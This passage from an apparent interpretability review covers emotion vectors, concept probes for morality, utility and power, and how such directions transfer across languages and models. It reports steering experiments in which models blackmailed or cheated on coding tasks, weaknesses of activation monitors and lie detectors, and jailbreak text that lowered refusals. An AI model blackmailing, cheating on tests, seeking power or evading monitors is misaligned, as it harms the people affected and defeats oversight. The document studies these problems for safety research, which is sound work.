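The table shows how often the model blackmailed or cheated when the researchers added or subtracted a vector 5% as long as a typical activation.

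| Steering | Blackmail, one scenario | Cheating, list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 100% |

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the 22% as an average over several scenarios in a shorter account, but report it for a single scenario in the full paper. If they used 50 runs for each blackmail figure, as they did for each prompt in a related test, the standard error of each figure is at most about 7 percentage points, far too small to explain the differences.

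Across seven impossible coding tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% with the "desperate" vector strongly subtracted to about 70% with it strongly added. Adding the vector often produced no visible emotion in the model's reasoning, while subtracting the "calm" vector produced outbursts in capital letters. A monitor that looks for signs of distress in the text could miss the effect of the "desperate" vector, though it might still detect the cheating.

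An emotion's effect on blackmail doesn't depend only on whether the emotion is unpleasant. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, and subtracting "nervous" increased it. Adding anger increased blackmail at low strength, but at high strength the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which doesn't count as blackmail. The blackmail rate can therefore fall while the behavior gets worse. Adding "calm" isn't a general remedy, because it also made the model more sycophantic.

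The effects on the model's preferences between activities are harder to interpret because those experiments used vectors ten times as strong. Sofroniew and colleagues added the "blissful" vector at that strength while the model read about defrauding elderly people. When asked to describe the activity, the model wrote about spreading happiness and never mentioned fraud. A higher rating for an activity may just mean that the model misread it.

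Steering also doesn't show whether the "desperate" vector represents an emotion or the kind of situation that causes one, such as a deadline with no good options. One way to tell would be to use the vector to score episodes in which a model under the same pressure calmly conceals what it's doing.

### Emotion vectors in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, but they have found emotion directions in open models. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* controls the input more strictly than the story method does, using texts without emotion words and varying only which emotion the model should express. Whatever guides the model toward each emotion still differs, however. Sofroniew and colleagues credit the paper with tracing the neurons and attention heads behind emotional writing.

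*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed the output of every model tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Steering also had odd side effects, including Chinese text from a Qwen model and emoji from a Gemma model. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know how the model had been steered agreed that its tone had moved toward joy or anger as intended. The joyful text stayed fluent, but the angry text became garbled profanity. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) looks for emotion concepts in models that also process images.

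Some replications add little. *Do Language Models have Emotions?* (NP-Easy-Alignment, 2026) scanned a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model for Zou's six emotions, using ten pairs of prompts per emotion. One pair tells the model to write either a furious monologue or one without any irritation, so the prompts themselves name the emotion. The scan then compares each layer with a direction computed from those same layers and includes no new texts.

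The open-model results are mostly about tone, which is easier to change than a decision. Anthropic's own study still seems to be the main evidence that an emotion vector can make a model blackmail someone.

### Emotion monitoring in audits

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring emotion vectors during training and use, and checking more closely when desperation or panic spikes. They argue this could catch more than a list of known bad behaviors, since desperation can arise in many situations. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, likens such monitoring and steering to psychiatric care.

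False alarms would be a problem for a monitor that used these scores. In the blackmail transcript, the "desperate" score first jumps when the executive begs a colleague to keep the affair private. When Sofroniew and colleagues scored transcripts from Claude's training, most of the highest scores came from emotional text that the task called for, such as role-play, or from emotional material in the prompt. A few were more interesting, such as high "panicked" scores when the software the model was operating got stuck. A useful monitor would have to separate cases like the stuck software from fiction and quoted emails.

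In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses emotion probes to help assess the model's welfare and emotion vectors to study misaligned behavior. According to *Emotion Probes*, a web summary of the card, Anthropic scored the model just before it replied to 450 questions about its own circumstances, and the scores were less negative than those of earlier models. In the card, Anthropic treats agreement between the probes, the model's behavior and its own reports as modest evidence that all three track something real.

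This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A score taken just before a reply largely predicts the reply's tone, so training that changes how a model talks about itself will probably change the score too. In Sonnet 4.5, post-training (the training that follows basic text prediction) raised the "brooding" and "gloomy" scores and lowered the "playful" and "enthusiastic" ones. When asked about being withdrawn from service, the model scored higher on "brooding" and gave a slightly gloomier answer after post-training than before. If a company trained a model to sound content, the model's reports, behavior and probe scores could all improve whether or not its welfare did.

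### Do the vectors show feeling?

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has *functional emotions*, meaning that representations of emotion concepts make it behave somewhat as a person with that emotion would. They take no position on whether Claude can have experiences. They also say that functional emotions differ from human emotions in that the model has no heartbeat or hormones, and the same vectors apply equally to Claude, the user and fictional characters.

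The Decoder reports that critics on social media accused Anthropic of heavily anthropomorphizing its model. Sofroniew and colleagues had already argued that avoiding such language has drawbacks too, because "desperate" refers to a pattern they can measure, with effects they can test. That is a good reason to use the word as a label for a vector, but it doesn't justify the other inferences people usually make when they call someone desperate, such as that the person is suffering.

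Other commentators accept the experiments but disagree about their significance. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, finds the similarity between patterns for related words uninteresting by itself, but considers Claude's emotion equivalents more substantial because they shape decisions, much as anxiety about an exam can make a student study. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) is stricter, arguing that the best current evidence supports the existence of emotion concepts but not of complete artificial emotions.

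Part of this disagreement is about duration. A person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas Claude's emotion scores mostly follow the words it is processing or about to write. Sofroniew and colleagues reply that persistence may be the wrong test for a transformer, which can retrieve the bad news from earlier in the text whenever it becomes relevant. But a model can retrieve a fictional character's grief in the same way, so this kind of recall doesn't show that the emotion belongs to the model.

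## Can moral judgment, utility and power-seeking be read?

A model can recognize that a scenario involves wrongdoing or power without being inclined toward either. A model that filters abusive messages has to recognize threats, for example, and one that summarizes the history of a coup has to track who controls the army. People who monitor AI agents mostly want to detect inclination, so a vector that responds to the topic would often mislead them.

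| | The text is about power | The text isn't about power |
|---|---|---|
| The model is inclined to seek power | It plans how to take over a company's servers | It fixes a printer and gives itself extra permissions along the way |
| The model isn't | It summarizes the history of a coup | It fixes the printer |

A topic detector would flag the coup summary and miss the extra permissions.

Zou and colleagues tried to separate a model's recognition of a concept from its own inclinations. They used a concept template to have the model judge a scenario, and a function template to have it play a character, such as a power-seeking person. They report that the function template tracks the model's inclinations better, but they support this with a demonstration and give accuracy figures only for recognition.

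### Recognizing utility, morality, power and risk

| Concept | Material | LAT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Pairs of everyday scenarios, one more pleasant than the other | 81.0% |
| Morality | Morally right and wrong behavior | 85.0% |
| Power | Scenarios with a ranking by amount of power | 72.5% |
| Probability | Events from highly likely to highly unlikely | 92.6% |
| Risk | Actions from not risky to very risky | 90.7% |

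The morality and utility scenarios come from the ETHICS dataset. Alexander Pan and colleagues published the power scenarios earlier in 2023, with labels for types of power such as coercive, economic, military and expert. Zou and colleagues ran a separate LAT scan for each type but report only one accuracy, so it's unclear whether some types were easier to read than others.

Power has the lowest accuracy, even though the researchers used its labelled rankings to choose the pairs, which takes far more labelling than choosing a sign and a layer. One possible reason is that each scenario gets a single score, even when the people in it have very different amounts of power, as when a judge sentences a defendant.

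GPT-3.5 generated the material for probability and risk. Each risk example has a one-sentence background and three possible actions, without their outcomes. Accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the riskier or more probable text got the higher score.

The 92.6% for probability may overstate how well the vector reads the probability of events. Training teaches a language model to estimate how likely a piece of text is, and sentences about unlikely events usually have unlikely wording. A vector that tracked only how surprising the wording was could therefore do well on this test. Testing it on familiar sentences about rare events, such as "I bought a lottery ticket and won the jackpot", would help to show whether it tracks the event or the wording.

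Zou and colleagues also write that, for probability and risk, LAT is often more accurate than asking the model, especially in smaller models. But the table they cite lists only LAT's accuracies, so it doesn't show the size of the advantage. They give both sets of figures for utility, where LAT was more accurate only in the 13B model, at 80.4% versus 78.7%.

### Does risk equal probability times harm?

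If a model has separate concepts of probability, utility and risk, they ought to fit together. Zou and colleagues tested this with a standard definition of risk as expected loss:

Risk(s, a) = E[max(0, −U(s′))]

Here s is the situation, a is an action, s′ is a possible consequence and U is its utility. The max sets the loss from good consequences to zero, and E averages the loss over the consequences, weighted by their probabilities.

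For each action, a larger model, Vicuna-33B, wrote the five most plausible consequences. The researchers then took utility and probability readings for each consequence from the 13B Llama 2 chat model, and used softmax to turn the five probability scores into probabilities. This invented example has three consequences of driving through a red light:

| Consequence | Probability score | Probability | Utility score | Contribution to risk |
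|---|---|---|---|---|
| You get home early | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| You get a fine | 1 | 0.24 | −2 | 0.49 |
| You hit another car | 0 | 0.09 | −10 | 0.90 |

The computed risk is 1.39. Most computed risks were small and a few were very large, so Zou and colleagues took their logarithms and plotted them against the scores from a separate risk vector. They report a clear linear correlation, particularly in the earlier layers, but give no coefficient in the text. They take this as a sign that the model's concepts are coherent.

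The risk formula needs a real zero point for utility, and a reading vector's scores don't have one. Adding 3 to every utility score in the example leaves the order of the consequences unchanged but lowers the risk from 1.39 to 0.63. Doubling the length of the probability vector lowers it to 0.39.

The two risk scores could also be correlated because the risk vector and the utility vector both partly measure unpleasantness. Risky actions tend to have unpleasant consequences, so the scores would then rise together even if the probability readings were useless. One could check this by repeating the calculation with all five consequences equally likely. If the correlation stayed the same, it would be no evidence of how the model combines probability with harm. The correlation was also clearest in the earlier layers, which is a little suspicious because utility readings were most accurate in the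 middle and later ones.

### Directions for moral values

Later work on morality often uses moral foundations theory, which divides human moral judgment into a few intuitive foundations, such as care, fairness and loyalty. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found a direction for each of six foundations in OLMo-2 7B, a small open model. Projecting out one foundation's direction damaged the model's continuations about that foundation more than those about the others. This gap grew from 0.12 at layer 4 to 0.32 at layer 14.

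The paper calls these checks preliminary and uncontrolled because it didn't compare the directions with random ones. Even with better controls, the checks wouldn't show that the model values loyalty. A model that can no longer write well about loyalty has lost something it needs for the topic, but a model that doesn't value loyalty would need the same thing to write about a traitor.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) tests its directions by steering with either a whole foundation vector or a combination of sparse autoencoder features. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) comes closer to measuring what the model itself values. It gives models a moral questionnaire designed for people and compares how persona prompts and activation addition affect their answers. But these answers are self-descriptions, so a vector that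 changes them may not change behavior. The same limitation applies to the risk questionnaires that Kocielnik and colleagues used.

### A false alarm about a gun

Zou and colleagues demonstrated their detectors for immoral and power-seeking inclinations on Vicuna-33B-Uncensored. Both scores rose when the model generated text about threatening or harming children with a firearm to get money. But the immorality score also rose at the words "use the gun" in harmless outputs.

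They suggest that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behavior, and conclude that the detector may not reliably track intent, "if one exists". Their honesty monitor had the same weakness. It's more damaging here because the function template was supposed to separate inclination from topic, and at least in this case it didn't. They don't report how often such false alarms occur.

The template may be partly responsible, because the vector captures whatever changes when "highly immoral" replaces "highly moral" in the instruction. That could be a readiness to act badly or an expectation that the text will contain bad acts. A phrase such as "use the gun" might raise that expectation without any instruction. Persona vectors for traits such as "evil" also start from instructed behavior, though they at least use replies that the model wrote.

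### Power and immorality in text games

Zou and colleagues also tried to change these inclinations by using LoRRA to train Llama 2 chat models toward or away from playing a "power-seeking and immoral" character. They then tested the models on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text games by Pan and colleagues that scores how much reward a player collects, how much power it gains and how immorally it acts. They averaged the scores over 30 games.

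| Model | Training | Reward | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Toward power and immorality | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 7B | None | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7B | Away from power and immorality | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13B | Toward power and immorality | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13B | None | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13B | Away from power and immorality | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Training the 7B model away from power and immorality lowered its power score by about 6% and its immorality score by about 7%, with almost no loss of reward. The 13B model changed by similar amounts and collected slightly more reward. Training toward power and immorality had less consistent effects, making the 7B model clearly more immoral but barely changing the 13B model.

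These effects are modest, and Zou and colleagues report them without margins of error. They also don't compare the training with the obvious alternative of telling the model to play a moral character, which is the instruction the training imitates.

The games test only control of power-seeking, though they are often counted as evidence about reading it. The LoRRA settings were the same as for honesty, so the training didn't use a reading vector. Nobody scored the model's activations during the games to see whether a high power score came before a power-seeking action.

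### Inferring utilities from choices

Reading a model's inclinations first requires a measure of them that doesn't depend on activations. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the models' choices as that measure. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes range from receiving a kayak to a devastating asteroid impact.

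They usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders. A model with no preference between two options sometimes picks "A" every time, and averaging over the two orders turns those answers into a 50% preference.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random number from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so the probability of choosing x over y is

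P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the result is Φ(1), or about 84%. The fit finds the means and variances that best match all the observed choices together.

A single set of utilities can fit a model's choices well only if those choices are reasonably consistent, and in larger models they were. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples.

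Mazeika and colleagues looked for these utilities in the activations of open models. They showed each model one outcome at a time and trained a linear probe on its activations to predict the mean and variance of the outcome's utility. The probe's accuracy on choices it hadn't seen rose with model size, and in the largest models it came close to that of utilities fitted directly to the choices. They conclude that the models represent utilities internally.

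The probe shows that activations on "You receive a kayak" contain information about how the model will rank a kayak. The activations would also contain this information if the model only knew what people tend to want. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have increasingly similar utilities, and they suggest overlapping training text as the cause. That fits this explanation. Like the logistic regression vector for utility, the probe might also predict well without capturing anything the model acts on.

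They also measured attitudes to power by labelling how much power each outcome would give an AI and correlating the labels with the models' utilities. Models of every size moderately preferred power that doesn't involve coercion. Larger models, with some exceptions, strongly disfavored coercive power. These results concern the models' inclination toward power more directly than anything in the 2023 paper, but they come from stated choices between hypothetical outcomes, not from activations.

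### Reading which task a model will choose

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, came closer to reading inclination. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and let each model choose which one to complete. They computed utilities from these choices among 6,000 tasks, then trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of each task's prompt.

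On tasks from topics missing from the probe's training data, its scores correlated with the utilities at 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen. To find out how much of this came from the content of the tasks, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on a separate text encoder, which processes the same text but doesn't make the choices. The second probe did worse for both models, and the gap was wider on unfamiliar topics.

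In their best test, they kept the tasks fixed and changed the model's inclination. They paired each of 500 harmful tasks with a harmless version on the same topic, added prewritten replies that carried out the tasks, and scored these under Gemma's default assistant persona and under an evil one. The table shows the average score for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones.

| Source of the score | Default assistant | Evil persona |
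|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The probe on Gemma's activations reversed its ranking when the persona changed, in line with what an evil character would prefer. A topic detector would give the harmful tasks about the same score under both personas. The text encoder also received the persona instruction, and its gap shrank by 2.22 points, while Gemma's changed by 5.67. So the wording of the conversation can explain part of the change, but probably not all of it.

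The vector also affects which of two tasks Gemma chooses. When Gilg and colleagues added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other, Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when they reversed the signs. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

This is good evidence that a reading can follow a model's preferences as well as the topic. It's less clear that "preference" is the right name for what the vector measures. The probe was trained on task choices, but it also scored true statements higher than false ones, with the averages 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma. It may measure something broader, such as whether a text is acceptable in its context. For a model told to be evil, harmful tasks would then count as acceptable because they fit its instructions. Gilg and colleagues argue against this interpretation because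 steering can make the model choose a task that goes against its persona. That shows that adding the vector can override an instruction, but the score without steering could still depend mostly on the instruction.

The results for Qwen are weaker. Steering had no comparable effect, and a probe trained on the default assistant was almost useless for predicting the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. The probe's failure matters for safety because a dangerous inclination could easily come from training, with no instruction in the prompt to reveal it.

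### Power-seeking in working agents

Evidence about power-seeking in current agents is limited. Zou and colleagues demonstrated their power detector on a 2023 chat model, Mazeika and colleagues measured attitudes to power with forced-choice questions, and Gilg and colleagues studied choices between tasks such as mathematics, coding and fiction. None tested whether a power reading predicts what an agent will do over a long job with real tools.

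Such a test would need cases like the printer repair, where the agent takes permissions it doesn't need and nothing in the text mentions power beforehand. It would also need agents whose job is to handle permissions. A useful score would rise before the first kind of agent acts and stay low for the second.

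## Do concept directions carry over to new contexts, languages and models?

Monitoring agents for a behavior such as power-seeking requires a vector that works on tasks nobody anticipated when extracting it. The vector may also have to work in other languages, on newer models, and on the same model after further training. A vector that transfers in one of these ways can still fail in another.

### New kinds of text

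Zou and colleagues tested transfer between contexts in three experiments. In the first, they looked for a direction for memorized text. They extracted one direction from famous quotations and quotations invented by GPT-4, and another from the openings of famous books, plays and poems and GPT-4's imitations of them. They report that each direction also separated the famous text from GPT-4's text well in the other set.

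The steering results are more specific. Without steering, the 13B Llama 2 model completed 89.3% of a new set of well-known quotations word for word. Subtracting the quotation direction lowered this to 47.6%, and subtracting the literary-openings direction lowered it to 37.9%. Shuffled versions of the vectors left it above 85%. The model's accuracy at dating historical events fell only slightly, from 97.2% to 96.2%. However, GPT-4 wrote all the unfamiliar texts in both datasets, so the directions may partly separate GPT-4's writing from human writing.

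The second experiment used a bias vector extracted only from racial stereotypes. The 13B chat model made 97% of its invented sarcoidosis patients women and 60% of them Black women. Subtracting the vector lowered these figures to 55% and 13%. It also stopped the model from assuming that "she" referred to a nurse. Zou and colleagues conclude that the model has a unified representation of bias. But stereotypical sentences tend to be more predictable than their opposites, so subtracting the vector may just have made the model less likely to choose the most predictable description.

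For the third, they extracted a harmfulness vector for Vicuna-13B from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. The vector classified new instructions with over 90% accuracy, even after they added text designed to defeat the model's safety training. That text cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 65% or 16%, depending on the attack. The model therefore doesn't seem to have mistaken the requests for harmless ones when it complied. However, the harmful and harmless instructions came from different datasets, and a vector that recognized each dataset's style might also have stayed accurate after the text was added.

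### The same vector on different inputs

Averages like these can hide large differences between inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on each question separately, using 40 multiple-choice datasets and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They computed each vector as a mean difference and added it at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they recorded

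preference = (model's raw score for the target answer) − (its raw score for the other answer)

and fitted a straight line. The slope is the question's *steerability*. If the preference is −1, 0.5 and 2 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, the steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the target.

Every dataset contained questions with negative slopes, and in several they made up almost half. Part of the variation came from whether the target answer was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No". The extraction data contained equal numbers of each, so better balancing can't fix this. Braun later looked for properties of the activations that predict such failures.

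Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually easy to steer with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, though, the vectors worked less well under the new prompts, particularly in Qwen. The rank correlation doesn't measure this drop, because it depends only on the order of the datasets and would be 1 even if every effect shrank by half.

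### Drift during a conversation

A context can also change while the model is in use. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier on Gemma 3 27B's activations to separate right from wrong answers to simple yes-or-no questions. They then asked questions at different points in a conversation and computed

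margin = sum over questions of (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)

A negative margin means that the classifier rates wrong answers as more factual than right ones. The margin turned negative after a few exchanges in which the user declared "opposite day" and the model gave reversed answers. An ethics direction also reversed.

Lampinen and colleagues then added opposite-day examples to the training data, much as von Klinski and colleagues later did with instructions that conflict with the truth. The new factuality direction worked for opposite day but still failed in longer conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in another, it describes the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic.

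The model's answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions | Right answers with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's activations change because it is playing a role, rather than because its beliefs change. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The margin changed much less after a science-fiction story that the model had supposedly written at the user's request.

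The direction was fixed throughout, so either the model's representation of truth changed, or the direction never represented truth and had always tracked the answer that suits the current role. Including opposite day in the training data would have ruled out only one version of that confound. Which explanation is true matters for theories of what models represent, but a lie detector based on the direction would fail in either case. Checking the detector on general facts halfway through the conversation would give false reassurance, because its readings on those facts stay accurate.

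The study covers only a few conversations. Some of its "factual" answers about machine consciousness are debatable, so the chakra results are clearer evidence. The change was somewhat weaker in the 12B Gemma model and small in the 4B one, so larger models may be more prone to it. The same steering intervention also sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

### Other languages

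Researchers test transfer between languages by extracting a direction in one language and applying it to texts in another without refitting it. Zou and colleagues worked in English. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) extended their approach to 16 languages and three model families, and found directions for human values in many languages. Bürger and colleagues' truth direction also worked in German.

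Emotion directions transfer well between widely used languages. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) derived directions from synthetic sentences, tested them on human-written text, including Spanish tweets, Hindi short stories and German plays from the 18th and 19th centuries, and found similar emotional geometry across these texts. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), vectors from English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 in a Qwen model and 0.85 to 0.93 in a Llama model. These vectors represent the task of classifying emotions rather than any one emotion, which may make them more alike.

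*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) found that steering directions for figures of speech, such as metaphor, also have shared components that work across languages. A direction from Chinese metaphors, for instance, could help steer English text. For each language, the paper tested the average of the other languages' directions, and what was left of the language's own direction after projecting that average out.

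Results are less consistent for languages with little training data. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes for grammatical agreement in 17 languages and tested all 272 ordered pairs. Probes transferred less well between languages that differed more in structure, with a correlation of −0.66. But the probes' accuracy in the languages they were trained on fell too, and in four languages it was no better than chance. A probe that can't detect agreement in its own language can't be expected to detect it in another, so the correlation is weaker evidence about shared representations than it seems.

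The same problem complicates comparisons between source languages. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that grammaticality probes for a small Llama model transferred better when trained on English than on other languages. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) studied probes for whether a model knows the answer to a question. Probes trained on widely used languages were the most accurate in those languages but transferred poorly to low-resource ones, while probes trained on Khmer had the best relative transfer.

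The properties differ between the two studies, but the measure of transfer may also matter. Suppose guessing is right 50% of the time. A probe whose accuracy falls from 90% to 75% in a new language keeps 62.5% of its advantage over guessing, while one that falls from 70% to 65% keeps 75%, even though the first probe is still more accurate.

The hallucination detector in *MultiHaluDet* (2026) did slightly worse in French than in English, clearly worse in Bangla, and worst in Amharic, which the underlying models had seen little of. The models may represent the relevant property less clearly in these languages, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that transfer failed. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to the languages tested for refusal, and found that transfer is a matter of degree and that similar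 directions don't always have similar effects.

### Repeating the extraction in another model

The simplest way to apply the method to a new model is to run the same contrasting prompts through it and compute a new vector, which usually works. Henry used the same pairs for 17 concepts in 29 base models. Projecting out a concept's direction reduced the separation between positive and negative texts by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. Tan and colleagues found that the datasets that steered Llama well usually steered Qwen well too (rank correlation 0.77), which suggests that steerability depends mostly on the dataset.

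However, the resulting vectors are not interchangeable between models. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) detected empathy with an AUROC of at least 0.996 in each of three models, but the agreement between probes applied across models was close to zero, from −0.06 to 0.18. There is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same coordinates, and their activations may not even have the same number of dimensions.

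### Moving a vector through a map

The alternative is to learn how one model's activations correspond to the other's. A researcher runs the same unlabelled texts through models A and B and fits a matrix M and an offset b so that

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

A steering vector v from model A then becomes Mv in model B. The offset drops out because v is a difference between activations. A reading vector w needs a map in the other direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c, since the aim is to give B's activations the scores that w would give them in A:

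w · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + w · c

The new reading vector is therefore Nᵀw, and w · c only shifts every score by the same amount.

Several studies have moved steering vectors between models this way. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted its map on the vectors that models use to score each possible next token. Steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters had mostly similar effects in the 8-billion-parameter model. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also steered larger models with vectors from smaller ones. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), transferred vectors could make a model answer in some languages but not others, with better results for more common languages. They worked less well for formatting instructions.

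Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, place every model's activations in coordinates defined by a shared set of anchor inputs, so they don't need to fit a map for each pair of models. They average the directions from several models in these coordinates and reconstruct the averaged direction in a new model. Across ten behaviors, directions from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families lined up closely.

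The largest test is by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They moved vectors between all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. One vector picks the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and another separates positive from negative film reviews. For the first, they measured

recovery = (accuracy with the moved vector − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with the model's own vector − accuracy with none)

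For example, Gemma-2-9B's own vector raises its accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 64% to 85%. A moved vector that reached 80% would recover 16 of those 21 points, or 76%. The results depended heavily on the texts used to fit the map:

| Texts used to fit the map | Recovery, ARC-Challenge | Recovery, TruthfulQA | Accuracy, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
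| 5,400 ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus similar texts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| The same, plus unlabelled texts from the task | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| None (the model's own vector) | 100% | 100% | 89.5% |

The map fitted on ordinary questions recovered little of the ARC gain, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. The questions contained no answers, while the vector is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, so the data used to fit the map lacked the kind of variation that the vector measures.

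Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a *coverage score*, roughly the length of the part of the vector that the map's texts cover, divided by the vector's full length. If those texts vary only along the first coordinate and the vector is (3, 4), the covered part is (3, 0) and the score is 3/5, or 0.6. Computing the score requires no labels from the new model. Across more than 16,000 runs, higher coverage scores were associated with higher recovery.

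Concept vectors seem to transfer between models better for reading than for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used maps fitted on neutral text to move truthfulness and sentiment vectors between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The moved probes kept 81 to 91% of their AUROC above the chance level of 0.5, so a probe that scored 0.90 on its original model might score about 0.84 on the new one. Moved steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set beforehand.

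### After chat tuning or further training

A base model and its chat version start from the same weights, so a vector from the base model can be applied to the chat version without a map, but it is less clear whether it still works there. Armstrong and colleagues used fitted maps to move vectors in both directions between four base models and their instruction-tuned versions. When the data used to fit the map included task texts, recovery was 93 to 101% for TruthfulQA and sentiment and 61 to 92% for ARC. This shows that the concepts in base and chat models correspond closely, but fitting a new map could hide changes that would stop the original vector from working without one.

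There seems to be little evidence on whether a vector still works unchanged after the model is trained further. In one discouraging result, Gilg's preference probe for Qwen became almost useless after the model was fine-tuned to be a sadist. Training can also shift the scores without changing the direction. For example, Claude's post-training raised its "brooding" scores, so an old cutoff may no longer suit the new model. After an update, it makes sense to test the old vector on labelled examples and compare it with a newly extracted one.

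### Why transfer works or fails

Similar geometry makes it possible for concept directions to transfer between models. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) compared how words relate to one another inside different models, using a similarity index on which 1 is a perfect match. Most pairs of models scored above 0.7 in nearly all layers. Overlapping training text is a likely reason, though the index can't show the cause.

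A simpler obstacle is that activations differ in scale between models. Sadeghi and Becker found that the variance per coordinate among texts of the same class was about 0.01 in their Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma, which gives standard deviations of about 0.1 and 60 to 80. Changing a coordinate by 1 is therefore a very large change in Llama and a negligible one in Gemma. They solve this by scaling each steering vector to the length of the activation it changes.

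A concept's direction can also change between layers of the same model. Henry followed each concept's direction through the stretches of layers where the concept takes shape. The directions at the start and end of a stretch had an average cosine similarity of 0.285, compared with 0.970 for repeated estimates of the same direction. A vector from one layer may therefore fail a few layers later, and matching layers by number between models of different depth makes little sense.

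### Predicting transfer

Some measures can roughly predict how well a vector will transfer before anyone tests it in the new setting. Tan and colleagues found that vectors transferred less well when the new prompt changed the model's unsteered behavior more, but the rank correlations were only −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. This drop in transfer is a practical problem because people usually steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't otherwise do. Similarity between activations also helps predict transfer. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) found that vectors worked better between languages that the model represents similarly, and *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes transferred only between tasks where their directions were aligned.

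The coverage score is the most promising predictor of whether a vector moved to another model will behave like the original. It doesn't predict whether the original tracks its concept. If a "correctness" vector actually responds to the length of an answer, a good map will produce a vector with the same flaw in the new model.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a way to check whether wording explains a probe's transfer to a new dataset. It trains a classifier on the original dataset's words and phrases instead of the model's activations, then tests it on the new dataset. Truth probes trained on statements about cities and their negations reached 96% and 99% accuracy on negated Spanish translations in two Llama 2 models. The wording classifier scored 50%, so wording alone can't explain the transfer.

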